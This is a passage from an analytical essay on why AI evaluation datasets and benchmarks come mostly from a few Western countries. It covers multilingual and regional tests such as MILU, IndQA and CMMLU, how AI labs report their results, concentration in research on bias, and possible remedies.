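Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.49% of its papers using a dataset made for the task. The only popular one was FFHQ, a collection of faces.

In most tasks, then, researchers had made plenty of datasets, but other researchers often preferred borrowed ones, so a shortage is unlikely to be the main cause of concentration. However, the figures for borrowing combine researchers who add new labels to an old dataset with those who use it unchanged.

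Koch and colleagues suggest that language research differs because its communities are larger or because text is easier to collect and label. Another likely reason is that a researcher working on Hindi can't simply use an English dataset, while a researcher in Delhi working on object recognition can use ImageNet. If so, institutions outside the West have a better chance of finding users for text and speech datasets than for image datasets.

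### The case for concentration

A benchmark becomes useful partly because many people use it. Repeated use exposes its errors and shows whether its scores are meaningful. Koch and colleagues add that only a few institutions have certain kinds of data, such as medical records or recordings from self-driving cars. If those institutions share their data, other researchers can work on the same problems.

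Sharing also spreads the cost. The $249,400 grant for Makerere University's African speech test comes to about $2,500 per paper if 100 papers use the test, or about $25,000 if only ten do. African laboratories would gain little by each building a separate test.

These are good reasons to have few benchmarks per task, but they aren't reasons for most benchmarks to come from a few countries. Researchers could get the same savings by agreeing on a test made in Kampala.

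Relying on a few datasets also has risks. Two of the eight main datasets in face recognition, MegaFace and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, had been withdrawn by the time of Koch's study. MS-Celeb-1M had caused a controversy over privacy. Researchers who stop using a withdrawn dataset can no longer compare new methods with earlier scores on it.

### Plenty of tests, few of them reported

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, found 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with benchmarks in languages other than English. The people who made the benchmarks worked in 148 countries. China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States accounted for at least 40% of the work. Of these five, only China's share grew steadily, from 10.4% to 16.4%. About 61% of the benchmarks used original text instead of translations.

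English was still the most common language in the collection, even though the team had excluded English-only benchmarks. But researchers who want a non-English test have far more options than the few that are commonly used.

Researchers keep using the same few datasets even when they work badly. Wu and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores with people's ratings of the models' answers. For XQuAD, a translation of part of the American dataset SQuAD, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.30. Eighteen months later, *Multi-SFT* (2026), a project to train models to follow instructions in several languages, still used XQuAD as a test. Its other tests included Meta's FLORES and Belebele, and multilingual versions of the American tests MMLU and ARC.

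Local tests can match people's ratings more closely than translated ones. CMMLU, which was written in Chinese, had a correlation of 0.68 with those ratings, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for translated tests. This supports the case for local benchmarks, but it is one test in one language, and Chinese has much more data than most languages. The lead researchers also worked at the Chinese company Alibaba, though the result is plausible given what Singh and colleagues found about the American content of MMLU.

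The reports that accompany new models can show which tests have become standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on two multilingual tests. One is Global MMLU, which extends the American MMLU test to 42 languages. The other is MILU, which tests knowledge in ten Indian languages and English and comes from AI4Bharat, the Indian laboratory behind IndicVoices. An earlier Anthropic system card also lists MILU.

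OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of results on subjects from hacking to string quartets, none of them from a test of multilingual ability or regional knowledge. The comparison with Anthropic is not quite fair, because a launch announcement is shorter than a full technical report, but the announcement shows which results OpenAI wanted customers to see.

The table compares some of the best-known datasets about regions outside the West.

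| Dataset | Region | Claude Fable 5.1 report | GPT-6 Astra announcement | Examples of other use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | India | Yes | No | Earlier Anthropic report |
| C-Eval and CMMLU | China | No | No | Tests of the Beijing Academy's CCI4.0 corpus |
| MasakhaNER | Africa | No | No | AfroBench, a set of tests for language models |
| SEACrowd | Southeast Asia | No | No | Longpre and colleagues' audit of datasets |

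Researchers have adopted these datasets, but mostly for work on the regions the datasets come from or on datasets themselves. This fits Hugging Face's finding that people mainly use models and datasets in the regions where they were made.

The task a dataset tests, as well as its origin, helps explain the gaps in the table. MasakhaNER tests whether a program can find names in a text, and neither company reports testing this in any language. Wu and colleagues found that name-finding made up a shrinking share of new multilingual benchmarks, while question answering grew quickly after 2023. A volunteer group that takes years to build a dataset can finish after the leading laboratories have moved on to other tasks.

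Use also varies, from a handful of downloads per dataset on India's AIKosh platform to tens of thousands of downloads and visits for Universal Dependencies. Universal Dependencies has been available for much longer, has common rules, and has held contests that required entrants to use it.

None of this shows what companies use for training. Anthropic describes its training data only as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models, so it could be using Chinese or Indian corpora without outsiders knowing. Even when developers name their training data, a dataset made outside the West can become popular without representing its makers' region. RefinedWeb, for example, is an English corpus made in Abu Dhabi.

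### High scores on the tests that laboratories do report

The standard multilingual tests are becoming too easy for the best models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU and scored 93.0% on MILU, compared with 93.6% and 92.9% for Fable 5. Differences this small make it hard to tell whether a new model has improved.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives more recent Global MMLU scores as a percentage of each model's English score. Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models listed, reaches 94.0% and 87.0%, so customers who choose it to save money face a larger language gap.

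These figures show that Fable 5.2 answers exam questions in Yoruba almost as well as in English. They barely measure its knowledge of Nigeria, because most of MMLU's cultural questions are about the West.

Newer regional tests still show a large gap. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates well-documented facts about a region from knowledge found mainly in local sources. The four leading models averaged 14.5 percentage points lower on the local knowledge. Models whose files anyone can download dropped almost as much, 14.4 points, and the best of them was 12.4 points behind the best model overall. A laboratory that reported only Global MMLU scores would miss most of these differences.

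Even a locally written test may not measure what users care about. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined five tests that appear in developers' reports, including the original *INCLUDE* and translations of American mathematics problems. Scores on these tests matched users' preferences poorly, because the tests mostly measure reasoning or memory for facts. Models that reason at length before answering scored far higher on *INCLUDE* than versions that don't, but users' ratings of their multilingual answers showed no similar gain. A test of how well a model writes Yoruba would need Yoruba speakers to judge the writing, which costs more than marking multiple-choice answers.

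### Laboratories that write their own regional tests

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes the company's own test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, among them a Telugu screenwriter, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. The experts wrote the questions directly in each language, along with ideal answers and a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. A second model marks the tested model's responses against the list.

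OpenAI says it built the test mainly because models already score very highly on MMMLU, its own translation of MMLU, and because existing tests rely too much on translation and multiple choice. It also mentions that India is ChatGPT's second largest market.

The content is about as local as a test can be, but OpenAI decided which questions to keep. It tried each question on its strongest models and kept only those that most of the models failed. This leaves room for scores to improve, but it also biases the test against OpenAI's own models, as the company acknowledges. A rival's model could score higher partly because it wasn't used to filter the questions. The scores are therefore best for comparing successive OpenAI models, as the company intends.

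The arrangement resembles the labelling contracts in Kenya, though the contributors are better known. Indian experts supplied the knowledge for a test that an American company holds. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how other researchers can get the questions. It can also stop reporting the results, and IndQA is missing from the GPT-6 Astra announcement less than a year later. But if Anthropic stops reporting results on AI4Bharat's MILU, an Indian laboratory can still run it on any model it can access.

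### Concentration in research on bias

Researchers who study bias might be expected to draw on a wider range of countries, since unequal treatment is their subject. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) checked this in 692 papers on bias in AI, nearly all from 2015 or later. Most of the team worked at a research centre in Nepal.

Authors in the United States led 48.7% of the papers. The Gini coefficient across the 52 countries with a first author was 0.78. It would be about 0.94 if the other 145 of Nwatu and colleagues' 197 countries were included with zero papers each. That is slightly lower than the comparable figures for datasets, 0.97 and 0.98.

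The American share was highest in the most general work, which defines fairness and develops ways to measure it. American authors led 58.3% of those papers, and Chinese authors led 1.3%. Health research was more balanced, with American authors leading 45.2% of papers, perhaps because doctors in every country need tools that work on their own patients.

Citations were even more uneven, with a median of nine per paper and a mean of 93.5. The three most cited papers together had 14,541 citations, about 22% of the total for all 692 papers, and the first author of each worked in the United States. China and India had the lowest median citations of the countries with enough papers to compare.

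Shrestha and colleagues worry that people who build systems for hospitals or courts adopt general definitions of fairness without checking whether those definitions suit the country. The study didn't test this directly, but Anthropic's September report provides a current example. Its section on bias uses BBQ, an American test of stereotypes common among English speakers in the United States. Caste, a major source of discrimination in India, is not one of BBQ's categories, so a model could get a perfect score and still treat a Dalit surname as a sign of low education.

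The study relied mainly on databases that index English-language research from richer countries, so it probably missed work in Chinese, Portuguese and other languages. Shrestha and colleagues think better coverage would shrink the imbalance without reversing it. That seems right for Africa and South America, but less certain for China, which has a large research literature of its own.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

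Academic credit is the easiest incentive to change. Koch and colleagues welcomed a new track for datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where their own paper won an award. Language researchers already had similar outlets, Koch told AIhub, and they also make more of their own datasets. This is only a correlation, and a conference track mainly rewards people for making datasets, when most tasks already had enough little-used ones.

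Shared tasks, in which an organiser sets a problem and teams compete on the same data, give more direct evidence of use. AfriSenti, a collection of tweets in 14 African languages labelled as positive, negative or neutral, was used in a 2023 contest at SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in language processing. The contest's main task drew 44 submissions. Many teams will evidently work on African data when a respected competition offers it, but the number of submissions doesn't show how many teams kept using the data afterwards.

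Universal Dependencies is a more encouraging example, because researchers kept using it after its parsing contests. But it was already growing quickly before the contests, so they may explain only part of its success.

Koch and colleagues also want substantial funding for dataset makers at less wealthy institutions. Koch told AIhub that a really good dataset can cost millions of dollars. Grants clearly produce data, as African Next Voices showed, but the evidence that researchers then use the data is much weaker, since projects mostly report how many hours, sentences and languages their datasets contain. Funders could set aside some of the money to run current models on a new dataset and publish the scores, so that later researchers can compare their own results.

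Better documentation would help people notice when a benchmark has a narrow origin. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) checked the records of 635 benchmarks against a standard list of details and found that the median record was 10.7% complete. Nwatu and colleagues found that most papers on language datasets also don't say which country the data represents. Requiring a country field would take little effort and make studies of concentration much easier. However, most researchers who use ImageNet or MMLU already know where it comes from, so a label alone probably wouldn't change their choice.

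Koch's suggestion that authors explain why a dataset suits their problem might have more effect. A team that tests a product for Kenyan farmers on American photographs would at least have to defend the decision. But reviewers would have to take the answer seriously, and they also expect to see the famous benchmarks.

Commercial demand may already have more effect than any of these reforms. MILU and IndQA are both about India, which has about a billion people who don't use English as their main language and a huge number of ChatGPT users. A laboratory in Laos or Senegal could make an equally good test, but American companies would have much less reason to report scores on it.
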